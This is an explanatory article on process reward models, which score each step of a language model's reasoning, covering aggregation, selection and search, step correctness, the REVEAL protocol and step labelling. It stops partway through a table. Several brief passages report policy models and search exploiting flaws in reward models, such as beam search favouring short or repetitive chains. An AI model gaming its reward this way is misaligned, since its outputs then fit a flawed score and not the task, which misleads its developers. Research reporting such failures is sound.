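# Process reward models for open-domain reasoning tasks

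## What process reward models are and which tasks count as open-domain

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each intermediate step of a language model's written reasoning. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole response and learns only from judgements of final answers or whole responses. Developers use both kinds of model to pick the best of several answers and to train language models to reason better.

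Early work on process reward models (PRMs) focused on mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome reward models on grade-school problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) presented a PRM for competition problems, trained on human labels for individual steps. Later work has tried to extend the method to law, medicine, factual question answering and free-form writing.

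### Scoring steps and scoring answers

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. A step is one unit of that chain, usually a line, a sentence or a paragraph. The model that writes the chain is called the policy model. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Uesato and colleagues treat each step as an action, so their policy produces the next step from the problem and the steps so far. A reward model is a second model, usually also built from a language model, that scores what the policy model has written.

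Take the question "Who died first, Mozart or Haydn?" and suppose that the policy model writes three steps:

1. Mozart died in 1791.
2. Haydn died in 1799.
3. 1791 is earlier than 1799, so the answer is Mozart.

The final answer is right, but step 2 is wrong because Haydn died in 1809. If we only check the final answer against the reference answer (the known correct one), the whole chain passes, and an ORM trained on such checks is given it as an example of a good response. A PRM is trained on step labels, and step 2 is labeled "wrong". Step 3 is harder to label because its comparison is valid but relies on a false date.

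The two models differ more in their labels than in their construction. Uesato and colleagues' ORM also makes a prediction after every step, but the label at each step records only whether the full chain ended in the correct answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* that an ORM reads the entire chain and can use the intermediate steps to predict whether the answer is correct. A good ORM might therefore give the Haydn chain a low score, even though its training labels don't identify step 2 as the error.

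### From step scores to one score

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, give a compact definition. A chain of thought is a sequence of $k$ steps, $S = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$, and a PRM is a function that maps the chain to $k$ scores between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{PRM}(S) \in [0,1]^k$$

The $i$-th number, $\mathrm{PRM}(S)_i$, is the score of step $s_i$. In the usual design, the model computes this score from only the question and the steps up to $s_i$, so it can score an unfinished chain.

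To compare two complete chains one needs a single number for each. The rule that produces it is called aggregation, and Zeng and colleagues consider three versions:

$$\mathrm{Aggr}_{\min}(S) = \min_i \mathrm{PRM}(S)_i$$

$$\mathrm{Aggr}_{\mathrm{avg}}(S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{PRM}(S)_i$$

$$\mathrm{Aggr}_{\mathrm{last}}(S) = \mathrm{PRM}(S)_k$$

Suppose a PRM scores the three steps about Mozart and Haydn 0.95, 0.10 and 0.75. The minimum is 0.10, the mean is 0.60 and the last-step score is 0.75, so the same chain looks bad, middling or fairly good depending on the rule. The minimum rates a chain no higher than its worst step, while the mean lets good steps offset a bad one. The last-step rule makes sense only if the final score already reflects the earlier steps. Lightman and colleagues used a fourth rule, the product of the scores, which they read as the probability that every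 step is correct. The product falls as chains get longer, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60.

Researchers disagree on which rule for combining step scores works best. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, got their best results by using only the last step's score. Their PRM had learned to estimate the chance that the policy model would reach the right answer from a given point, so its last score in effect rates the answer itself. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), the last-step rule did poorly for PRMs with human step labels and much better for models whose labels came from final answers, which fits this explanation. On questions from the same 14 subjects, Zeng and colleagues found that the minimum worked best, while Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between the minimum, mean, product and last step. The best rule probably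 depends on what the step labels measure.

### Choosing among sampled answers

PRM scores have two main uses, and the simpler one does not change the policy model. The policy model answers the same question $N$ times, with some randomness so that the chains differ, and a selection rule picks one answer based on the scores.

Majority voting takes the most common final answer and needs no reward model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as self-consistency. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school mathematics problems, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions. Because majority voting gives such a large gain without extra training, it is the baseline that a PRM has to beat.

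Weighted majority voting adds up the aggregated scores of all the chains that share a final answer, and picks the answer with the largest total. If $a_i$ is the final answer of chain $S_i$, the winner is

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a] \cdot \mathrm{Aggr}(S_i)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$ equals 1 if the chain gives answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Best-of-N ignores agreement between chains and returns the answer of the single chain with the highest aggregated score.

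The rules can disagree. Suppose a policy model answers a multiple-choice question five times, with these (invented) PRM scores:

| Response | Answer | Step scores | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | B | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | A | 0.70, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | B | 0.90, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5 | C | 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

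Answers A and B have two votes each, so majority voting returns A if it breaks ties in favour of the answer that came up first. With the minimum rule, weighted majority voting gives A a total of 0.50, B a total of 1.10 and C a total of 0.80, and returns B. Best-of-N with the same rule returns C, because response 5 has the highest minimum. The three methods would still disagree if a sixth response with answer A and a minimum of 0.10 broke the tie in A's favour, because the other two winners would not change. Applying the last-step rule to the same PRM scores changes the totals to 1.55 for A, 1.30 for B and 0.80 for C and gives response 1 the highest single score, so weighted majority voting and best-of-N both return A.

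Weighted voting tends to help a little, or at least do no harm. Uesato and colleagues found it about one percentage point better than taking the single highest-scoring sample, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain. *SCAN* (2025) tried both selection methods with the minimum step score and the last-step score, and reports better results from the weighted vote.

Step-level beam search uses the scores earlier, while the chains are still growing. In the version Snell and colleagues describe, the search has a fixed number of beams $N$ and a beam width $M$. With $N = 16$ and $M = 4$, for example, the policy model writes 16 candidate first steps, the PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best $N/M = 4$. The policy model then writes four possible second steps from each of these, which again makes 16 candidates, and the cycle repeats until the chains finish or reach a limit of 40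 rounds. A weighted majority vote over the finished chains decides the answer. A variant called diverse verifier tree search, which *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also evaluates, splits the beams into subtrees and searches each independently, so that chains from one high-scoring early step cannot displace all the others.

Beam search relies on the PRM far more heavily than best-of-N does, because a bad score at step 2 permanently removes a chain. On competition mathematics, Snell and colleagues found that beam search clearly beat weighted best-of-N at small budgets but often fell behind at large ones. On easy questions, its accuracy dropped as the search got bigger. They attribute this to the search exploiting errors in the PRM. Some of the winning chains ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long. Beam search stayed ahead on moderately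 hard questions, where the policy model seldom found the right answer on its own.

### Training the policy model

The other use changes the policy model itself. In reinforcement learning the policy model writes many chains, each chain earns a reward, and an update to the model makes high-reward chains more likely in future. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A verifier is anything that decides whether an answer or a step is right, whether a rule, a program, a person or a model. A process reward is instead a sum over the steps:

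$$R_{\mathrm{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$ given the question and the steps up to that point, and $T$ is the number of steps.

An outcome reward is easy to obtain wherever a verifier exists, but it doesn't show which step caused the success or failure. The Haydn chain would receive an outcome reward of 1, and training would make the false date a little more likely along with the correct answer. A process reward can penalise the false date in step 2 without penalising step 1. According to the textbook, process rewards are harder to collect, and easier for the policy model to exploit if they measure the wrong thing.

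The two uses also make different demands on a PRM. A PRM that only ranks finished samples can at worst pick a poor answer that the policy model would have written anyway. In training, the policy model shifts towards whatever the PRM scores highly, so a small systematic error in the scores can become a consistent flaw in the model's outputs. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a PRM is safe to train against. Lightman and colleagues tested only selection and left training with the PRM to later work.

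### Four kinds of open-domain task

*OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "open-domain" for problems that lack exact answers. In the broader sense, the term covers any reasoning task outside mathematics and code, including multiple-choice law questions, which do have exact answers. For a PRM, the subject of a task matters less than how it can be checked. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reward models in general. It distinguishes tasks with a quick deterministic check, tasks that allow a partial check or a comparison with a reference, and fully open-ended tasks where only human preferences or learned substitutes are available. For scoring steps, it helps to distinguish four kinds of task.

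Multiple-choice questions are the open-domain tasks closest to mathematics, because a program can compare the chosen letter with the reference and all the selection rules above work unchanged. The usual source is MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with up to ten options each in 14 subjects, including law, history, philosophy and health. However, the chosen letter gives very little information about the reasoning behind it. A random guess among ten options is right one time in ten, and a chain that misstates a legal rule can still reach the correct option.

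Short free-form answers with a reference are harder to check. Suppose the question is why grapefruit juice raises the blood level of some cholesterol drugs, and the reference answer is "it inhibits the enzyme CYP3A4 in the gut wall". A response that reads "compounds in the juice stop the intestine from breaking the drug down" is correct but shares almost no words with the reference. *P2S* (2026) identifies this variety of wording as the reason a direct, verifiable reward is hard to design for such questions. It also makes voting difficult. Uesato and colleagues note that majority voting and its weighted form both depend on final answers matching exactly. Wang and colleagues limit their method to answers from a fixed set, although they suggest that a good test of whether two responses agree would extend it. In practice that test is often a model judge, which is a language model prompted to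 assess an answer or a step.

Some questions need retrieved documents. The policy model searches, reads the results, reasons about them and perhaps searches again, so a step is one search or reasoning turn. An evaluator can check whether the final answer matches a reference, if there is one, and whether the retrieved passages support each factual statement, a property called attribution. Checking attribution tests a single step regardless of how the chain ends, which is mostly not possible in the other kinds of task, though a passage can be wrong or out of date. Yang and colleagues treat retrieval as a boundary case because the search supplies evidence while the final reward may still rest on a known answer. The reward model can search as well. *OpenReward* (2025) equips one with outside tools so that it can look up information while it judges long answers.

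Instructions and essays with no reference answer are the furthest from mathematics. A request for a cover letter or an argument about zoning policy has many good responses and no correct one. Voting is meaningless when no two responses are the same, which leaves best-of-N and search methods that do not end in a vote. Steps are also hard to define, because a paragraph in an essay need not be a premise for the next. The training signal has to come from a learned judgement of quality. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training with a rule-based answer checker left the quality of open-ended responses low, whatever questions the model trained on. With a reward model instead, the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, was 65.8 after training on mathematics prompts and 79.4 after training on chat prompts alone.

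The categories overlap. A long research report that cites its sources can be checked against the cited passages but has no reference answer, so it belongs with both the retrieval questions and the essays.

The methods for building PRMs outside mathematics differ mainly in which of these tasks they suit. Continuation labelling scores a step by sampling many continuations from it and counting how many reach the reference answer, so it needs answers that are easy to compare, such as those to multiple-choice questions. Methods that reward a step for making the reference answer more probable don't need an exact match, so they suit short free-form answers, but they still need the reference. *Dynamic and Generalizable Process Reward Modeling* (2025) lists dependence on objective reference answers among the main limits of existing process rewards. Checking steps against evidence requires documents.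 For essays and open instructions, the remaining option is to infer scores for parts of a response from judgements of whole responses.

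## What makes a reasoning step correct

A label of "right" or "wrong" on a step can refer to at least four properties: whether the step follows from earlier steps, whether a source supports its facts, whether it is relevant to the question, and whether it makes the policy model more likely to reach the right answer. These properties tend to occur together in short arithmetic problems, where the question supplies the facts and most steps are calculations. A step can easily have some of them and lack others when the policy model has to draw on its own knowledge.

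### Four properties of a good step

Here are five steps that a policy model might write while answering "Who died first, Mozart or Haydn?" (Mozart died in 1791 and Haydn in 1809.)

| Step | Follows from earlier steps | Facts supported | Relevant | Raises the chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mozart was born in Salzburg." | No inference | Yes | No | No |
| "Haydn was born in 1732 and Mozart in 1756." | No inference | Yes | Partly | May lower it |
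| "Haydn died in 1799." | No inference | No | Yes | Yes |
| "1791 is earlier than 1799, so Mozart died first." (after the false date) | Yes | No new fact | Yes | Yes |
| "Haydn was born first, so Mozart died first." (after the birth dates) | No | No new fact | Yes | Yes |

The step about Salzburg is true but does not help answer the question. The birth dates are true and loosely relevant, but they may lead the policy model to guess that the older man died first. The false date for Haydn still produces the right answer through a valid comparison.

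*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes a strict and a loose reading of "follows from earlier steps." The strict reading requires the earlier steps to entail the new one, while the loose reading only requires that the new step not contradict them. Every step that introduces a fact, such as "Haydn died in 1809," fails the strict test because the earlier steps don't imply it. Open-domain chains contain many such steps, so an evaluator needs either the loose reading or a separate test for facts.

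Lee and Hockenmaier also define coherence, which requires earlier steps to state whatever the new step relies on. "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if no earlier step has introduced the 42, even if a reader could work out where it came from. How much a chain may leave out is partly a matter of taste. The survey mentions the line "A part of something is present in that something", which one dataset marks as necessary and another as unnecessary.

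Whether a wrong step is unsupported or a bad inference depends on the information it draws on. In another of the survey's examples, a step gives 1965 as the year of Einstein's death. The step is unsupported if the question gives the year as 1955, but it is a bad inference if the earlier steps instead give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76.

Relevance concerns what a step is about. In an example from *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022), a step that looks for someone's brother-in-law is irrelevant because the question asks for a grandchild. For *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025), Do, Hwang and colleagues hired mathematics teaching experts to label relevance and coherence separately from correctness. They call a step coherent if it follows logically from earlier steps, which is a broader sense than the survey's. Among solutions to grade-school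 problems with at least one wrong step, those whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. These labels seem to carry information that correctness labels miss, although the comparison rests on only about 50 flawed solutions.

The chance of reaching the right answer is a forecast, whereas the other three properties describe the step itself. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, use the name PRM only for models that judge the current step, and call models that forecast success value models. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), however, notes in a footnote that some researchers define PRMs as forecasters, and Snell and colleagues used a PRM of this kind for beam search. Continuation labelling also measures the chance of success, so a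 PRM trained on such labels could reasonably give "Haydn died in 1799" a high score. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) separates the two judgments. Its model first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, then uses those predictions to estimate whether the step lies on a good path.

Reasoning chains with bad steps often reach the right answer. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected chains from ten models that had to answer from supplied passages. They call a step unfaithful if it makes a claim that the passages neither state nor imply. Of the test chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The figure for ordinary chains may differ, because the test set consists of chains on which three model judges disagreed.

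### Where one step ends and the next begins

A label also depends on where the evaluator divides the reasoning into steps. According to *PDCR* (2026), the most common method is to use simple rules that start a new step at each line break or at the end of each sentence. Other systems train the policy model to write markers such as "Step 1:", or divide the reasoning according to the model's confidence in the next token (a word or piece of a word).

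Treating each sentence as a step is convenient, but a sentence can contain several claims. "Haydn died in 1799, which is later than 1791, so Mozart died first" contains a wrong date and a valid inference, and one label cannot express both. Punctuation is also an unreliable guide to where steps end. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) splits text at full stops and semicolons, which suits its artificial arithmetic problems, but in a legal answer the same rule would split "Smith v. Jones" in two.

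Zhang and colleagues split solutions at double line breaks, so their steps are closer to paragraphs. Step length then depends on formatting habits, which a model picks up from its training data. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, object that double line breaks separate connected thoughts and produce too many steps in long chains. They replaced the line breaks with spaces, had a language model regroup the text into self-contained units, and trained a policy model to write in such units. The splitting rule may matter little for choosing among finished answers. When they applied their PRM to another model's solutions to the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it picked the right answer 50.0% of the time with splits at double line breaks and 53.3% with splits at words such as "reconsider", a difference of one problem.

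*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits the chain without regard to meaning, cutting it after a fixed number of tokens and moving each cut to the next line break. A slice may start halfway through an argument, so it makes little sense to ask whether it follows from the previous one. The method doesn't depend on that question, because it only measures how much each slice raises the probability of the right answer, and any stretch of text can raise that probability.

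In a search system, one turn may contain a query, the results and the policy model's interpretation of them. The model may write a sensible query but misread the results. A single label for the turn then combines two judgments, whether the query was a sensible choice and whether the model's claim about the documents is correct.

The way a reasoning chain is divided into steps also affects its error rate. If one sentence in a ten-sentence chain is false, 10% of the steps are wrong when each sentence counts as a step, but 50% are wrong when each five-sentence paragraph does. Error rates from benchmarks that divide steps differently are therefore not comparable.

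An evaluator's judgment also depends on how much of the chain it sees. Do and colleagues compared model judges that read the whole chain with judges that read only the question and the steps up to the current one. On grade-school problems, hiding the later steps raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy against human correctness labels from 63% to 87%, and GPT-4o's from 90% to 93%. But Llama 3 8B's accuracy on relevance fell from 89% to 86%, possibly because the need for a step often becomes clear only later.

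### The REVEAL protocol

The most explicit procedure for open-domain questions comes from Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. Their benchmark is called REVEAL, short for Reasoning Verification Evaluation, and treats each sentence as a step. Human annotators make up to four decisions about it:

1. Is the step relevant, meaning that it might help to answer the question? An irrelevant step does not make the chain wrong.
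2. What type of step is it? An attribution step brings in knowledge that needs checking against an outside source, a logical step draws an inference from the question or earlier steps, and some steps do both.
3. If the step brings in knowledge, does a given evidence paragraph support it fully, support it partially, contradict it or leave it unsupported?
4. If the step draws an inference, does that inference follow from the previous steps? The answer is undefined if the step comes after an incorrect logical step.

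When a step both states facts and draws an inference, annotators judge the facts as if the logic were right, and the logic as if the facts were right. None of the four decisions depends on the chance of reaching the right answer.

Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the separation with the question of whether California or Texas has the larger population. The chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, concludes that Texas has more, and answers "Texas". The Texas figure is wrong. Annotators of logic take the stated figures as given, so they mark the comparison as correct, and only the sentence with the false figure is marked incorrect. The Haydn chain would get the same pattern of labels, even though its final answer is right.

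Jacovi and colleagues split the annotation into two tasks because close reading of evidence and critical thinking about an argument interfere with each other. In one task, annotators read the whole chain and judged relevance, type and logic. In the other, they compared a single step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs.

The questions in REVEAL come from four existing datasets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need unstated background knowledge. MuSiQue questions require linking two facts, for example to identify the other child of a named person's father. In Sports Understanding, the model has to decide whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. Fermi questions call for rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Three language models from 2022 and 2023 generated the reasoning chains. The main part of REVEAL has 704 questions, 1,002 chains and 3,360 steps,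 with five annotators per chain for each annotation task.

Most of the faults were factual. Annotators found 98.6% of the steps relevant and 87.5% of the logical steps correct, but only 43.8% of the attribution steps had full support. A step without full support appeared in 77.3% of the chains, and a logical error in 18.5%. Unsupported steps can still be true, as were 21 of the 40 that the researchers examined by hand. In most of those cases, the retrieved paragraph was on topic, but confirming the step took further knowledge, such as what the initials "ACM" stand for.

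Agreement between annotators was modest. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic. Jacovi and colleagues treated a chain as undecided if it contained a step for which fewer than three of the five annotators chose the same label. They released these 224 chains, 18% of the total, separately from the main 1,002.

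Much of the disagreement was about the standard to apply. For disputed attribution steps, annotators most often disagreed about how much general knowledge to use (for example, whether an animal with prey counts as a "predator") and where partial support ends. For disputed logical steps, the most common problem was a calculation or unit conversion that was hard to verify. Clearer instructions would probably help. Pham and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, of 0.82 for whether a step is faithful and 0.75 for the type of error. However, their annotators worked from the same passages as the policy model and could reject unsuitable chains first.

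Jacovi and colleagues then tested five automatic verifiers from 2022 and 2023 on the main set. Four were general language models with a few worked examples in the prompt, and one was a smaller T5 model trained to decide whether one text implies another. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages an accuracy-like score for each class, so a verifier gains little by always choosing the most common label.

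| Verifier | Attribution (supported or not) | Attribution (supported, contradicted or neither) | Logic | Whole chain, one decision | Whole chain, from step decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2-20B | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
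| T5 classifier | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 | – | – |

The small T5 model was the best at recognising support and the worst at logic. The language models tended to accept any inference as correct. GPT-3, for instance, had an F1 of 86.7 on correct logical steps and only 32.2 on incorrect ones. On relevance, the verifiers called everything relevant, and none scored above 64.1 at telling the step types apart. All four language models judged whole chains better when the verdict was based on their separate decisions about each step. Lee and Hockenmaier conclude from these scores that skill at checking facts is a poor guide to skill at checking logic, so one evaluator may not be enough for both. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on so few verifiers.

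Newer models do better, though *GRACE* scores them differently and uses harder chains. On that test, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an average F1 of 81.5 for labelling steps as faithful or unfaithful, GPT-5.4 reached 78.5, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 45.8. Logic is no longer the weakest area for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the two sets of exam-style logic questions than on the two sets that require facts from several passages, while GPT-5.4 did worse on the logic questions. Telling the judge what counts as an error also made a large difference. Pham and colleagues normally gave it a list of error types, such as drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow. Without the list, Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 77.5 to 68.8.

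### The first-error convention

REVEAL leaves the logic of a step undefined once an earlier inference has failed. Most PRM research in mathematics applies a broader rule, the first-error convention, which treats every step after the first wrong one as wrong or discards it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) states it formally by labelling the chain so far instead of the single step. Let $y_t = 1$ if any of steps 1 to $t$ contains an error, and $y_t = 0$ otherwise. Then

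$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t$$

so a chain that has gone wrong stays wrong. The justification is that later steps inherit the error, which makes it unclear what their own correctness would mean. The rule also saves labour, since an annotator can stop at the first mistake.

Zhang and colleagues remove the later steps from their training data, while *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* keeps them with negative labels. Testing also uses the convention. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark of mathematical solutions, the task is to find the earliest paragraph that contains an error.

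The rule works well for a proof in which each line depends on the one before, but poorly for a list of facts. In the Texas chain, the false figure comes first, so the rule also rejects the next sentence, even though that sentence states California's population correctly and does not depend on the Texas figure.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) avoids this by linking each step to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to check it. A step with its own fault is a native error, while a valid step that rests on a false premise is an accumulation error. The California figure would then be correct, and the comparison with Texas would be an accumulation error. In the paper's tests on mathematics problems, language models identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately when they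 checked each step against its premises alone.

The convention has more trouble with chains that correct themselves, as in this example:

1. Mozart died in 1791.
2. Haydn died in 1789.
3. So Haydn died first.
4. Wait, Haydn was in London in 1794, so 1789 must be wrong. Haydn died in 1809.
5. 1791 is earlier than 1809, so the answer is Mozart.

Yang and colleagues propose two rules for such chains. Under "error propagation", a step that builds on an earlier mistake is wrong. Under "error cessation", a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is right. The four schemes would label the example as follows:

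| Step | First-error convention | Propagation and cessation | Premise links | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Correct | Supported |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Native error | Contradicted |
| 3 | Wrong | Wrong | Accumulation error | Logically correct |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Correct | Supported, logic unclear |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Correct | Logically correct |

The first-error convention marks the correction and the sound conclusion as incorrect along with the mistake. A PRM trained this way may learn to score corrections too low, and Yang and colleagues found that three published PRMs judged self-correcting solutions less accurately than error-free ones. Step 4 is also hard to judge under REVEAL's protocol, which checks an inference against the earlier steps, because step 4 contradicts one of them. Lee and Hockenmaier see the same problem in existing metrics generally, which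 score remarks like "Wait, this reasoning is not correct" low because they contradict what came before.

All four schemes mark step 2 as wrong. A forecast of success from that step might not, because a policy model that usually corrects its own mistakes would still reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) handles this case by having a model judge read the rest of the chain and instructing it to mark a step as incorrect if later text corrects a flaw in it.

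### Two defensible lines of argument

So far every example has had one right answer. Suppose instead that a by-law bans vehicles from a park, as in a standard example from legal philosophy, and the question is whether the ban covers electric scooters. One chain starts from the ordinary meaning of "vehicle", a machine that carries people, and reaches the conclusion that the ban applies because a scooter is such a machine. Another starts from the by-law's purpose, keeping the park safe and quiet, and reaches the conclusion that the ban does not apply because a slow scooter is no more of a nuisance than the bicycles the park already allows.

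Each conclusion follows from the steps before it, and both chains are relevant. A dictionary could support the definition, and the preamble to the by-law could support the claim about its purpose. Neither source shows whether wording or purpose should decide the case. The two chains differ on this question, which a court's earlier rulings may or may not have settled. An annotator who prefers one approach could mark the other chain's second step as wrong and, under the first-error convention, would then reject everything after it.

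The chance of reaching the right answer does not show whether a step is correct in this case. If the reference answer is "the ban applies", the step about the by-law's purpose gets a low score because it makes that answer less likely. With the opposite reference answer, the scores would reverse even though the reasoning had not changed.

A good legal answer would probably discuss both arguments, and a test for contradictions might flag steps that support opposite conclusions as errors. Medicine has similar cases. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives its top coherence score only to reasoning that integrates competing lines without contradiction, and an unresolved tension lowers the score to 3 out of 5. The score depends on how the parts of an answer fit together, so it can't be given to a single step.

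Conditional wording removes part of the difficulty, because "if the ordinary meaning decides, the ban applies" and "if the purpose decides, it does not" can both be correct in the same chain. A PRM could still penalise a misquoted by-law, an invented precedent or a conclusion that does not follow. But the four properties give it no basis for choosing between ordinary meaning and purpose, so that choice needs a separate judgement, perhaps of the whole answer.

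Existing benchmarks mostly leave out questions that cannot be answered from the passage alone. *GRACE*, by Pham and colleagues, draws on ReClor, a set of questions from law and business school admission tests, and LogiQA, a set from civil service exams. Many of these questions ask which new fact would weaken an argument, and a passage cannot support or contradict a fact that it does not mention. A filter that kept only questions answerable from the passage alone removed 65% of ReClor and 52% of LogiQA.

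## How step labels are produced and used to train a model

Step labels in mathematics first came from people, and later also from sampled continuations and model judges. The two later methods replace most of the human work with computation, but they introduce errors of their own.

### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels, from problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition maths questions. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 fine-tuned to write one step per line produced the solutions, and labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The labellers saw the reference answer to each problem but not a reference solution. Seeing a reference solution might have biased them towards one method.

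Lightman and colleagues define "neutral" in two ways. In the main text, it covers ambiguous steps, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In their labelling instructions, a step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and positive if it also makes progress towards the solution. Under the second definition, the label depends on usefulness as well as correctness. Counting neutral as positive or negative hardly affected the results. Using the product of step scores, the PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems when neutral counted as positive, and for 77.4% when it counted as negative.

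The raw collection has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing quality-control items and steps that labellers could not finish leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. In an early phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several alternative next steps at a time and could write their own. They spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions, so in the main phase they received complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. To join the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on a screening test of 30 problems.

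The researchers chose "convincing wrong-answer" solutions for labeling, which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have scored at least one step of such a solution wrongly, so a human label on that step improves the PRM more than a label on an obvious error. The main phase had ten rounds, and the researchers retrained the PRM for each. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase were correct, although 74% of the steps were.

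A separate experiment used smaller models, with the large PRM supplying the labels instead of humans. A similar selection rule was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. Retraining the selecting model between rounds made the experiment unstable, and the researchers could not determine why. The rule also needs an automatic check to identify wrong answers, and no such check exists for an essay or a legal memo.

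For the main test, the researchers held back 500 MATH problems and sampled up to 1,860 solutions for each. The PRM beat both an ORM and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead grew with more samples. The ORM was only slightly better than majority voting. The comparison between the PRM and the ORM is not quite fair to either model, because the ORM was trained on about ten times as many solutions, while the PRM's were more carefully chosen.

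A second comparison removed the difference in training data by training small reward models on identical solutions. One model learned from the large PRM's labels for each step, another from the large PRM's single right-or-wrong label for each solution, and a third from an automatic check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The large PRM's whole-solution labels also gave better results than the answer check, probably because the check accepts solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

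Lightman and colleagues also tested their large models on 234 questions from recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
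| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM kept its lead in chemistry and physics, where the ORM did worse than majority voting. But the questions were exam questions with checkable answers, and many involved calculation, so the result is weak evidence of how a PRM would perform in law or history.

Human annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) labelled solutions to commonsense questions from StrategyQA as well as to mathematics problems. They had a standard solution to compare against and applied the first-error convention.

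### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labellers with continuation labelling, so its labels are forecasts of success. A model called the completer receives the question and the steps up to $s_i$, and writes $N$ continuations that end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$. If $a^*$ is the reference answer, the soft label is the share of continuations that succeed:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

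The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds:

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose notebooks come in packs of 6 for £9 and Ann needs 30 notebooks. The question is how much change she gets from £50, and the right answer is £5. A policy model writes the four steps below, and the completer writes eight continuations from each. The counts are invented.

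| Step | Continuations that reach £5 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
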